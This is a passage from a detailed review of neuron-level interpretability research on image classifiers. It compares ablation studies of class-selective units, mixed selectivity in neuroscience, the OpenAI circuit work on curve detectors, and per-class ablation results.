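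This check is weaker than it sounds. Two measures can each have a correlation of 0.7 with importance and none with each other, if they pick up different parts of it. They are guaranteed to be positively correlated with each other only if the squares of their correlations with importance add up to more than 1, and 0.7² + 0.7² is 0.98. The ablations are much more direct evidence.

The comparison does show that importance isn't random. Morcos and colleagues stress that some units matter more than others and that one can predict which, though not from class selectivity. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the magnitude of a feature map may be a deciding factor. That would explain why the selectivity index predicts importance poorly, because doubling all of a unit's activations doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction and leaves the index unchanged.

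### Batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation and four without. Those with batch normalisation were much more robust to cumulative ablation and, unlike networks trained with dropout, remained more robust throughout. Their feature maps were substantially less selective but had more mutual information with the classes. These two findings are compatible, as the example of the two units suggests. Batch normalisation seems to favour units that carry information about several classes over units that carry information about one.

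The two groups agree on this point, since Bau and colleagues had found fewer concept detectors with batch normalisation. They used different data, architectures and scores, which makes their agreement more convincing. Morcos and colleagues also found that class selectivity increases with depth, as the number of object detectors does in Network Dissection.

Bau and colleagues treated the loss of detectors as a drawback of batch normalisation and called for ways to get its benefits without that loss. Morcos and colleagues took the fall in selectivity as a reason to ask whether highly selective units are useful at all. Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation can't settle this, because batch normalisation changes a great deal about training besides selectivity. It may improve a network for other reasons and make its units less selective as a side effect.

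Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in all their convolutional networks unless they noted otherwise. The correlations in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ablation results therefore come from networks in which training had already discouraged selective units. The standard AlexNet of Bau and colleagues had no batch normalisation. Its detectors might be no more important than its other units, but we can't infer that from ablations in the networks of Morcos and colleagues.

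### How far the conclusions go

In their discussion, Morcos and colleagues write that highly class-selective units "may actually be *harmful* to network performance". They add that methods based on analysing highly selective units, or on finding the input that activates a unit most, "may be misleading". In the abstract, they say only that selective units may not be necessary for strong performance.

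The evidence supports the milder version better. Removing a harmful unit would improve the network. A correlation near zero means only that selective units contribute about as much as the others, and even a negative one means only that they contribute less, not that they do harm. The remaining support for harm comes from batch normalisation, which has the difficulty just described. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos tested the idea more directly by training networks whose units were less selective.

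The abstract also suggests that networks which generalise well reduce their dependence on individual units "by reducing their selectivity". If, as the ablations suggest, a unit's selectivity has little to do with its importance, it isn't clear why making units less selective should make a network depend on them less. The suggestion could still be true, since differences between networks may have different causes from differences between units in the same network. But again the only evidence is that batch normalisation changes both selectivity and dependence on individual units.

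The ablations give researchers a reason to be cautious about studying only the most selective units, which are no more important than the rest and may be unrepresentative of them. But the ablations don't show that the description of any one unit is wrong.

Morcos and colleagues also say that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that it is unclear whether their results carry over to features such as edges, textures or parts. In at least one case, the results appear not to carry over. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found in 2018 that ablating units with a strong preference for lines at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than ablating units with a weak one. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes this pattern in shallow layers and notes that ablating filters in deeper layers has little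 overall effect. Angle is a much simpler property than those in most of Network Dissection's labels, so this doesn't tell us much about selectivity for objects such as lamps. But it does mean that even if class selectivity doesn't predict importance, other kinds of selectivity might.

Morcos and colleagues also address Network Dissection's finding that networks with more object detectors tended to do better on action40. They warn that the two studies are difficult to compare because they used different data and different measures of selectivity. They then suggest that network size and depth could explain the finding. If a fixed fraction of units are detectors, a network with more units will have more detectors, and so will a deeper network if selectivity increases with depth. Larger and deeper networks may also perform better for reasons unrelated to their detectors.

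Size probably explains part of the correlation, but the training task matters too. Among networks based on AlexNet or a derivative of it, the one trained on scene labels had the most detectors.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Morcos and colleagues say their finding is consistent with recent neuroscience. Several of the studies they cite concern mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to a combination of aspects of a situation. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, the term first described neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning and memory.

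In the central study, *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The task had 24 conditions, given by four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two types of memory test. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of these factors. For example, one responded to a certain object when it came first, and more strongly in one type of test than in the other.

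Rigotti and colleagues then altered the data so that no neuron had any ordinary selectivity for one of these aspects, such as the type of test. They added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both types but kept the differences between individual conditions. A linear classifier that read all the neurons together could still tell which type of test it was.

A small example shows why a brain might want such neurons. Let $a$ and $b$ be two features that are each either 0 or 1, and suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of them is present. If it takes a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ and compares it with a threshold, no choice of weights will do. Each feature alone would have to push the sum above the threshold, both together would have to keep it below, and so would neither. Now add a neuron that responds only to the combination, with activation $ab$. The sum

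$$a + b - 2ab$$

is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, so the later neuron can do its job. With more features, a varied set of mixed neurons allows many more distinctions of this kind.

The monkeys' behaviour suggests that this matters in practice. When they made mistakes on the recall test, the population's activity varied along fewer dimensions, which reduced the number of distinctions a later neuron could make. The identity of the objects could still be read from the activity, so the monkeys hadn't simply forgotten them. Rigotti and colleagues recommend that researchers pay less attention to neurons with easily interpretable responses and more to those with mixed responses. Morcos and colleagues gave similar advice about artificial networks five years later.

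In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) looked for separate types of neuron in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on more than one sense. They found that aspects of the task were distributed randomly across the neurons, with no evidence of categories.

These studies make the DeepMind result less strange, since they show that neurons without a clear preference can be useful. They provide less evidence about whether neurons with a clear preference are important, which only removing them could test. The comparison is also loose, because a unit that responds only to the combination of stripes and the shape of a horse has mixed selectivity for features but perfect selectivity for the class "zebra". Rigotti and colleagues similarly note that neurons that each responded to just one of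 the 24 conditions would also have allowed many distinctions, so they had to check that their data did not look like that.

Later work has extended the idea beyond the prefrontal cortex. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) conclude that the phenomenon is "ubiquitous". Medical Xpress (2024) quotes them as extending it to sensorimotor processes such as object recognition, which is closer to what an image classifier does. But Stefano Fusi, who worked on both the 2013 and the 2024 papers, and his colleagues won't rule out specialised neurons in more realistic computations, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*.

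### From "class-selective" to "interpretable"

On 21 March 2018, DeepMind published *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, an account for a wider audience. In it, Morcos and Barrett (2018) ask whether "more easily interpretable neurons" are also more important to a network. They answer that "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, are no more important than "confusing neurons", which are active for a seemingly random set of images. A diagram shows a confusing neuron with pictures that include a burger, a giraffe and a house.

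The post's version changes the claim, though it is much easier to remember than a correlation of 0.095. The paper compares units with high and low class selectivity, whereas the post compares interpretable units with uninterpretable ones, as if the distinction were the same. Nobody in the experiment judged whether a unit was interpretable. If selectivity were the test, the imaginary animal detector, which scores 0.29, would count as confusing, and a unit that responds to a hundred unrelated ImageNet classes, which scores 0.82, would count as interpretable. Real networks may contain few such units, but we can't tell how many from the experiment.

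The change matters because Bau and colleagues had tried to measure interpretability. They had scored units for concepts without ablating them. Morcos and colleagues did not score the units they ablated in this way, but a reader who knew only the post could easily think that DeepMind had ablated Network Dissection's detectors and found them unimportant. The post omits the caveat about feature selectivity, which would have made this clear.

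Morcos and Barrett also mention "sentiment neurons" and "Jennifer Aniston neurons" as examples of the kind of neuron researchers have focused on. But the text model that contains the sentiment neuron has no "positive review" output class, and the experiments on image classifiers didn't test anything like that neuron.

In other respects the post is more cautious than the paper. Morcos and Barrett do not suggest in it that selective units are harmful or that studying them is misleading. They say that individual neurons may be much less important than they seem, and that researchers should try to explain all neurons, including the ones that are hard to interpret. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos similarly call studies that question the role of class selectivity "a bulwark against the intuitive appeal of focusing on single neuron properties". Following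 that advice does not require researchers to believe that cat neurons are useless, only to ablate a unit before assuming that the network depends on it.

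## The circuit researchers' view that neurons are understood through their weights

After 2018, a group at OpenAI went on studying a network unit by unit, in much more detail than before. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the case for this approach in *Zoom In*. They relied heavily on the pattern of weights connecting the units of one layer to those of the next, which earlier studies had made little use of. The essay appeared in Distill in March 2020 and opened a series of articles on circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, and a feature is a property of the input that a network represents.

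Most of the work concerns InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Bau and colleagues included the same network in their comparison of architectures, under the name GoogLeNet. The circuit researchers use "neuron" for a whole feature map, which the earlier studies call a unit.

### A divided community

Olah and colleagues believe that networks consist of meaningful, understandable features, but they describe the research community as "divided" on this. They cite Network Dissection among the papers that report meaningful neurons, along with the object detectors of Zhou and colleagues and the sentiment neuron. Some of the sceptical papers they cite argue that networks respond mainly to texture, local structure or patterns that people can't perceive. Another, by Donnelly and Roegiest, questions what the sentiment neuron really does. *Zoom In* cites only the 2018 paper by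 Morcos and colleagues for the claim that meaningful features are "less important than uninterpretable ones".

That wording is stronger than the "no more important" of DeepMind's own post, and it fits only the CIFAR-10 results. Both *Zoom In* and the post also go beyond class selectivity, the only kind of selectivity the ablations had tested. Olah and colleagues add that many of the sceptical papers take "a highly nuanced view" that readers have not always picked up. They may have been responding to how readers understood the finding as much as to the finding itself.

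Olah made the same distinction in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk at CVPR, a computer vision conference. He lists Morcos and colleagues under "a skeptical literature" and attributes the disagreement to machine learning's lack of a tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron represents. *Zoom In* mentions another difficulty, that people often lack clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with an object. The unit in Network Dissection that switched from white dogs to waterfalls is an earlier example of this difficulty.

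The essay and the slides respond indirectly, without disputing the ablation results or criticising the selectivity index. They present evidence that certain neurons do detect what they appear to detect, and they describe a research aim for which this matters whatever an ablation shows.

### Features, circuits and universality

Olah and colleagues call their three claims speculative and compare them to the claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, while the third turned out to be badly wrong. The researchers see value in stating a strong version of an idea even if it may be false.

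The circuit researchers claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that features correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. They often find it most helpful to talk about individual neurons, but they never claimed that every feature has its own neuron. Their claim is therefore more modest than Bau's comparison with grandmother neurons, and the argument that random directions can also look meaningful does not refute it. *Zoom In* already describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Still, most of the essay's worked examples are single neurons that respond to one thing, and the claim about features is much easier to test on those.

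Circuit researchers claim that they can understand both features and circuits, the small networks that features form when connected by weights. They also claim that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, which they call universality.

Olah and colleagues call their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine detail, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They had also seen a couple of these simple features in networks trained on scenes. Training doesn't directly reward a network for detecting curves, so if curve detectors keep appearing, they are probably useful for classifying images. But this is weak evidence that they are important, because a feature could be useful enough for training to produce it and still make little difference to the finished network if other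 features serve much the same purpose. Finding correlated neurons in two networks also doesn't show that the networks share a feature, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

### What an accuracy drop leaves out

The group's long-term aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Olah pictures a network as a list of variables, such as ones for curves, wheels and dogs facing right, each with question marks where its definition should be. He divides the task into two steps, which he calls "not at all easy". The first is to understand all the neurons correctly, and the second is to understand the weights between them.

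The order matters. Leaving positions in the image aside, the activation of neuron $j$ in one layer depends on the activations $a_i$ in the layer before it:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. We can't interpret a weight of 0.3 until we know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Researchers have long been able to read the weights in the first layer because its inputs are pixel colours. In later layers, they have to understand the neurons before they can read the weights.

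Ablation is of limited help in understanding what a neuron computes. It measures the neuron's importance as a single number that combines its effects through all later neurons, usually over all images. Two neurons can have the same importance but compute quite different things, and a neuron can compute something definite and have no measurable importance.

For example, suppose two neurons have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are both 1 when a curve is present and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron for circles computes $\max(0, a_1 + a_2 - 0.5)$. When a curve is present, the circle neuron's activation is 1.5. Ablating either curve neuron lowers it to 0.5, and if the network needs only a positive value, its answers stay the same. Ablating the neurons one at a time would therefore give each an importance of zero, even though the circle neuron would never be active if both were ablated. The weights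 from the two curve neurons are both 1, which shows that the circle neuron uses both.

Olah and colleagues don't spell out this reply to Morcos and colleagues, but it follows from their aim. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unimportant neuron isn't worth explaining, but it doesn't address the original warning. The weights in the example show that the circle neuron uses the curve neurons, but not that the circle neuron affects any of the network's answers. Researchers still have to measure performance to find out whether an explanation of some neurons accounts for much of it.

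### The evidence for curve detectors

To persuade sceptics, the group chose neurons that respond to curves. Almost everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors, while many people doubt that they have detectors of ears or cars, and curves lie somewhere in between. The best-studied curve detectors are ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 called mixed3b, or 3b. Each of them prefers curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

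| Argument | What the researchers do | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjust an image until the neuron is highly active | Causal (they change the image) |
| Dataset examples | Collect ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron to different degrees | Correlational |
| Synthetic examples | Draw curves, lines and corners and record the response | Causal (they change the image) |
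| Joint tuning | Rotate pictures and record the response of all the curve detectors | Causal (they change the image) |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights that lead into the neuron | Weights |
| Feature use | Read the weights that lead from the neuron to later ones | Weights |
| Handwritten circuits | Build a curve detector by choosing the weights themselves | Weights |

Olah and colleagues explicitly claim a causal link only for feature visualisation, but drawing and rotating images are interventions too. In all three cases, a change in the image causes a change in the neuron's activation. Ablation tests whether the neuron affects the network's answers, which none of the seven arguments does. A reader who hears that the evidence for curve detectors is causal could easily miss this limit.

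In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report the experiments on the neurons' behaviour in detail. They point out that "this neuron detects curves" can mean that the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany them, that it responds to curves of many sizes and colours, or that it has no second function. They also claim that the ten neurons form a family that covers every orientation.

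Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. This makes it unlikely that the neurons respond about equally to curves and to something else. But images that maximally activate a neuron may not show how it behaves the rest of the time, so the researchers also looked at responses to ordinary pictures, mostly for one neuron, 3b:379.

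That neuron is active in only 11% of cases. Its strongest activations came from clear curves at its preferred angle, and its weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off that angle. Many of the top pictures were of clocks, so to rule out that it was a clock detector, Cammarata and colleagues split the activation into the contributions $w_{ij}a_i$ of the neurons in the previous layer and visualised those. The contributions came from the curves in the pictures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues had used the same arithmetic to explain single predictions, but with the weights of a classifier they had added rather than the network's own weights.

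Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves that faced more than 45 degrees away. His groups matched the strong activations well, but the neuron was often weakly active for pictures he had classed as unrelated, and weak activations are far more common than strong ones.

How much this matters depends on how one counts activations. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size, on the grounds that a barely active neuron has little influence on the next layer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for 100 pictures, 50 for two pictures, and zero for the rest. The two strong activations are about 2% of the cases in which the neuron is active, but half of its total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation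 of 3b:379.

The researchers call the measure conservative and say the result is consistent with a curve detector. The result also leaves 45% for pictures that Cammarata had put in other groups. They attribute this to noisy images and labelling errors, and their visualisations did show faint curves in many of the pictures he had classed as unrelated. He had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of pictures of curves, and they suggest that the neuron may be better at finding curves than he was. That is plausible, but if we treat every mismatch between the neuron and the labels as a labelling error, the labels can never be evidence against the neuron being a curve detector, so a second person's labels would have helped.

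Most of the pictures that Cammarata classed as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues did not publish a figure for how many curves the neuron misses, because they thought labelling errors would dominate the figure. Those misses would have lowered the neuron's Network Dissection score. In this respect, the evidence for curve detectors meets a looser standard than Network Dissection, the method it builds on, though in most other respects it is much more thorough.

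Drawing curves avoids the labelling problem, because the researchers know exactly what is in each image. Simple drawings at the right angle and curvature raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. These results are probably the best evidence that the neuron responds to curves in general. But tiny changes in angle or curvature could also change the activation greatly, and *Curve Detectors* describes the neurons as "fragile".

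### Reading the algorithm off the weights

All of these experiments treat the neuron as a black box, as Network Dissection had, whereas the arguments from weights are based on the connections that produce its activation. The layer before 3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in 3b. When both detectors respond most to a similar orientation, Olah and colleagues found positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the earlier one responds at many points along the same curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places, so they reduce the later neuron's activation.

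The pattern of weights also rotates with the detector's preferred angle. The researchers could not have produced this by choosing which pictures to show, so it is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking. The pattern explains why the neurons respond to curves and makes an unrelated second cause less likely, although the group doesn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

The reading is also approximate because the published grids ignore a step between the two layers. InceptionV1 mixes the first layer's neurons into a smaller number of intermediate values, sets any negative ones to zero, and then applies the 5 by 5 filters. The grids multiply the two sets of weights together without setting negative values to zero. If an intermediate value is $\max(0, a - b)$, the multiplied weights are 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the multiplied weights give a contribution of −2,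 but the actual contribution is 0. Olah and colleagues mention this and still find the simplification useful.

Of the seven arguments, the one about how later neurons use the curve detectors comes closest to addressing whether the detectors matter. Neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as expected. This shows that the network uses the information, which a high selectivity score or a high overlap with a concept cannot show, but it leaves open how much the network's answers depend on that information.

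The group also built its own curve detectors. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to produce them. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-built neurons with the natural ones on drawings of curves and found that their responses were similar across a range of sizes and angles. Building such neurons requires a working account of how to detect curves. It is less certain that InceptionV1 detects them in exactly the same way, since different weights could give similar responses to the same drawings.

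The group also applied the approach to more complex features. InceptionV1 has to tell apart many breeds of dog, and it has many neurons for dogs' heads. Olah asks how we could know that a neuron that appears to detect dogs' heads isn't detecting snouts or a special kind of fur. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which a simple texture detector would not need. *Zoom In* traces a circuit of such neurons across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, a mirrored one detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The researchers were surprised to find something this elaborate, because the network could have responded to eyes, snout and fur in any arrangement.

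### Dropping a neuron and counting the rest

One test in the 2020 slides is an ablation. Olah reports that when the researchers removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified right-facing animals. He offers this as a reason to think the group isn't fooling itself.

Here, unlike in DeepMind's ablations, the description of the neuron predicts which pictures the network will get wrong, and that prediction could have failed. So the edit is evidence that the description is right and that the network uses the neuron. But it is a single, selected example. A full test would measure error rates for animals facing left and right, before and after the edit, and repeat this for neurons nobody chose for their clarity.

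The circuit researchers do not appear to have published an experiment repeating DeepMind's comparison of selectivity and importance on InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* mentions editing circuits to ablate neurons, but only as a technique that came out of the research. The group's work therefore neither confirms nor contradicts DeepMind's finding.

The comparison would have been useful because so much of the network remained unexplained. According to Olah, the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well" in 2020, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The share in the rest of the network must therefore have been below 30%. He also says that no one understands any non-trivial neural network.

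If the group understood the easiest neurons first, the other 7,000 may work differently and matter just as much. Morcos and Barrett had raised the same concern when they urged researchers to explain the confusing neurons too. Olah's plan also covers those neurons, since its first step is to understand every neuron. But he and his colleagues were more optimistic. After what they describe as thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable, and that many neurons are mysterious only at first.

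### The criticism from Leavitt and Morcos

In October 2020, Morcos, by then at Facebook AI Research, and Matthew Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relies too much on intuition. Their first example is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Most of its values lie close to the centre in one dimension, but in many dimensions almost all of them lie in a thin shell some distance away. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 units. In a normal distribution with that many independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance from the centre is about 16 and varies by only about 0.7. Intuition from one dimension fails here, and Leavitt and Morcos suspect that studying one neuron at a time may mislead researchers in a similar way.

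They also cite saliency methods as an example of pictures that misled researchers. These methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. Several produced almost the same pictures after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The pictures had looked convincing because they emphasised edges, which people find important anyway.

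Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking visualization of a single neuron encourages people to assume that it shows everything the neuron does, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. They add that judging images by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. They name *Zoom In* among the works that make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties".

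The word "solely" is unfair to an essay that draws on synthetic stimuli and the network's weights. The circuit researchers had also tested whether the image represents the neuron, by examining 3b:379 at every level of activation. They had less evidence that a neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, beyond the way later neurons use the curve detectors and the edit to the head detector. The criticism that their examples may not be typical is justified. The ten curve detectors are about 0.1% of the network, and Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. These are good reasons to study curve detectors first, but they make them a poor sample of the network's neurons.

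Olah and colleagues had promoted claims about circuits as "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. A claim such as "3b:379 detects curves" is falsifiable, since several of their experiments could have contradicted it. They accept that this rigour limits such claims to a much smaller scope than claims about the behaviour of a whole network. Leavitt and Morcos ask for hypotheses about how the network as a whole functions, so the two sides can both be right about falsifiability.

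The broader claim that neurons are typically understandable is harder to test, because a neuron that nobody has understood might only need more study. Researchers could make the claim falsifiable by picking neurons at random, deciding in advance what would count as understanding one, and checking their descriptions on new images.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by starting with a deliberately bad one, that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". They don't attribute it to anyone, but it resembles the claim in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of networks. They object that "foundation" is too vague to test. Predicting that such neurons exist is better but still weak, because neurons can exist without mattering. Predicting that ablating them lowers accuracy is better still.

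Leavitt and Morcos use curves as the example in their strongest version. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary for the best accuracy, then ablating curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on pictures with round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should reduce it more. If networks rely more on features spread across neurons, then removing a direction that represents curves but doesn't lie along any one neuron's axis should do more damage. The circuit researchers had well-studied curve detectors to run this test on, but neither side reported carrying it out. The edit to the head detector follows the same logic but doesn't include the measurements.

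The two groups also mean different things by "meaningful". *Zoom In* calls a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property of the input that people can put into words. In its post about training networks to be less class-selective, published in the same month as the critique, Meta AI (2020) urges researchers to build their methods on characteristics "that are actually meaningful". It means characteristics that a network needs to perform well. A curve detector could be meaningful in the first sense but not the second. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which sense matters for explaining a network, though how much the well-understood neurons contribute to performance is an empirical question.

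*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) returned to the same neurons four years later. According to the paper, the original project was held back because too many of them were polysemantic, which was "a roadblock for neuron-based circuit analysis", not because they were unimportant.

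## Whether a unit can matter to some classes but not to the average

When Olah's group removed a head detector from InceptionV1, the network made new mistakes on animals facing right. An average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have mixed those mistakes with the results for cars, furniture and everything else. Morcos and colleagues had used this kind of average to measure importance. In June 2018, Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba, three of whom had worked on Network Dissection, published a reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the ablations and confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that removing a unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing the average. They concluded that Morcos's result was compatible with the earlier work on interpretable units, and that looking only at overall performance can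 miss important effects.

### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, which has 1.6 million pictures of 365 kinds of scene. They ablated units one at a time and measured accuracy for each class separately, using images held out of training.

Unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

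Each class has the same number of test images, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the $N$ classes:

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \Delta A_c.$$

The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points. Averaged over all 365 classes, that is about 0.1 points, or about half of the overall drop of 0.2 points. Because the figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, the two classes' share could be anywhere from about a third of the drop to all of it.

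The formula also means that removing a perfectly specialised unit, one that affects only a single class, can lower overall accuracy by at most $1/N$, which is 0.27 percentage points for Places and 0.1 for ImageNet. By this measure, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by half a point is more important than one whose removal leaves the network unable to recognize bedrooms.

This is a good explanation of the DeepMind result for ImageNet, but it works less well for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes. A loss of 23 points in one of ten classes would lower the average by 2.3 points, which would be easy to notice. Yet selectivity was almost unrelated to importance in the MNIST network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 networks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did not test networks with so few classes.

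Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, emphasise that the average can also stay still because gains in some classes offset losses in others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did see slight gains in a few classes, but found no meaningful connection between those classes and the unit. The bed unit doesn't need this explanation, since averaging over 365 classes is enough to make its losses look small.

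### The worst-hit class for each unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarised a unit's effect on single classes by its maximum class accuracy drop, the largest loss of accuracy in any one class when the unit is ablated. In the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet, ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. However, the largest maximum class drop was 50 points, and more than half of the units had one above 10 points.

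The classes that lost accuracy were usually related to what the unit detected. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In the ImageNet AlexNet, a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mattered for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, presumably because all three often carry lettering.

However, the worst of 365 classes will always show some loss, even if the ablation only disturbs the network at random. Suppose removing a unit changed 2% of the answers in every class from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. The expected change in each class's accuracy would be zero. But Places has 200 test images per class, so the change would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the worst of the 365 classes would typically lose about 4 points. For ImageNet, with 50 test images per class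 and 1,000 classes, the worst class would typically lose about 9. Small maximum drops therefore mean little, especially for ImageNet, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for a drop of 23 or 50 points in a class that fits the unit.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar unevenness from an independent experiment, in which researchers ablated units of the first hidden layer one at a time in 20 networks. For some classes, the loss of accuracy varied much more from unit to unit than for others, which suggests that the networks represented those classes more selectively.

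### Units chosen for the damage they do

Zhou, Sun and colleagues next removed several units at once. For a given class, they found the unit whose ablation lowered accuracy most, removed it and repeated the search. On average over all the classes, removing five units this way lowered the accuracy of the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The network's average accuracy was only about 50% to begin with, so the larger drop eliminated most of it. Removing units at random had a negligible effect.

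An obvious objection is that a procedure that searches for damaging units is bound to find some. The comparison with random units shows that the network isn't so fragile that losing any ten of the layer's 256 units would ruin its accuracy on a class. But the chosen units may still owe some of their apparent importance to peculiarities of the test images. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on the validation set throughout and mention no further images for checking the choice of units, so the figures of 28 and 40 points are probably somewhat too high.

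Two of their other experiments answer the objection better. The first reuses the random rotation from Network Dissection. The researchers rotated the layer's activations, fixed one rotated variable at zero instead of a unit, and rotated back. If class-specific damage came from removing any direction at all, fixing a rotated variable at zero should have caused as much of it as fixing a unit at zero.

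This is a fair comparison, because a rotation preserves length. If $f$ is the activation vector at some position and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the rotated axes, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \langle f, q_k \rangle^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^2.$$

Averaged over the layer, ablating a rotated variable removes as much squared activation as ablating a unit, but from different pictures. Ablating the bed unit removes a lot from pictures of bedrooms and little from pictures of beaches, whereas ablating a random mixture of units removes some from almost every picture.

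The units had larger maximum class drops than the rotated variables, both in AlexNet's fifth layer and in the last stage of the ResNet. The researchers took the worst class for both, so that choice can't explain the difference. Units also mattered slightly more to overall accuracy, though the researchers had to magnify the scale to show the gap. As in the original rotation experiment, the comparison is only with random directions.

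The other experiment tested whether one can say in advance which class a unit's ablation will damage most. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained five Places AlexNets from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple classifier to the fifth-layer units of three networks and tested it on the units of the other two. It used one of three descriptions of each unit:

| What the classifier knew about the unit | Most damaged class predicted correctly |
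|---|---|
| Its IoU with each visual concept | 38.67% |
| The correlation of its activation with the network's predicted probability for each class | 38.28% |
| Its selectivity for each class | 38.08% |
| Average of the three predictions | 39.06% |

A uniform guess among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time. Always guessing the class harmed most often would do better. The researchers don't say how much better, but it is unlikely to come near 39%. They point out that concept alignment did best, but the two test networks have only 512 units between them, so the scores of 38.67% and 38.08% correspond to 198 and 195 correct predictions. A difference of three units isn't evidence that one description is better than another.

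Still, this is perhaps the most convincing result in the paper, because the classifier had to predict the class without any information about the ablation. It also links Network Dissection's concept labels to what a network loses when a unit is removed, which the original paper had not done. The test was strict. Predicting "bedroom" for the bed unit would have been wrong, because removing that unit hurt youth hostels more. But the classifier was wrong for about three units in five, which is compatible with Leavitt and Morcos's observation that the class a unit prefers isn't always the one its removal damages.

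### Batch normalisation and dropout

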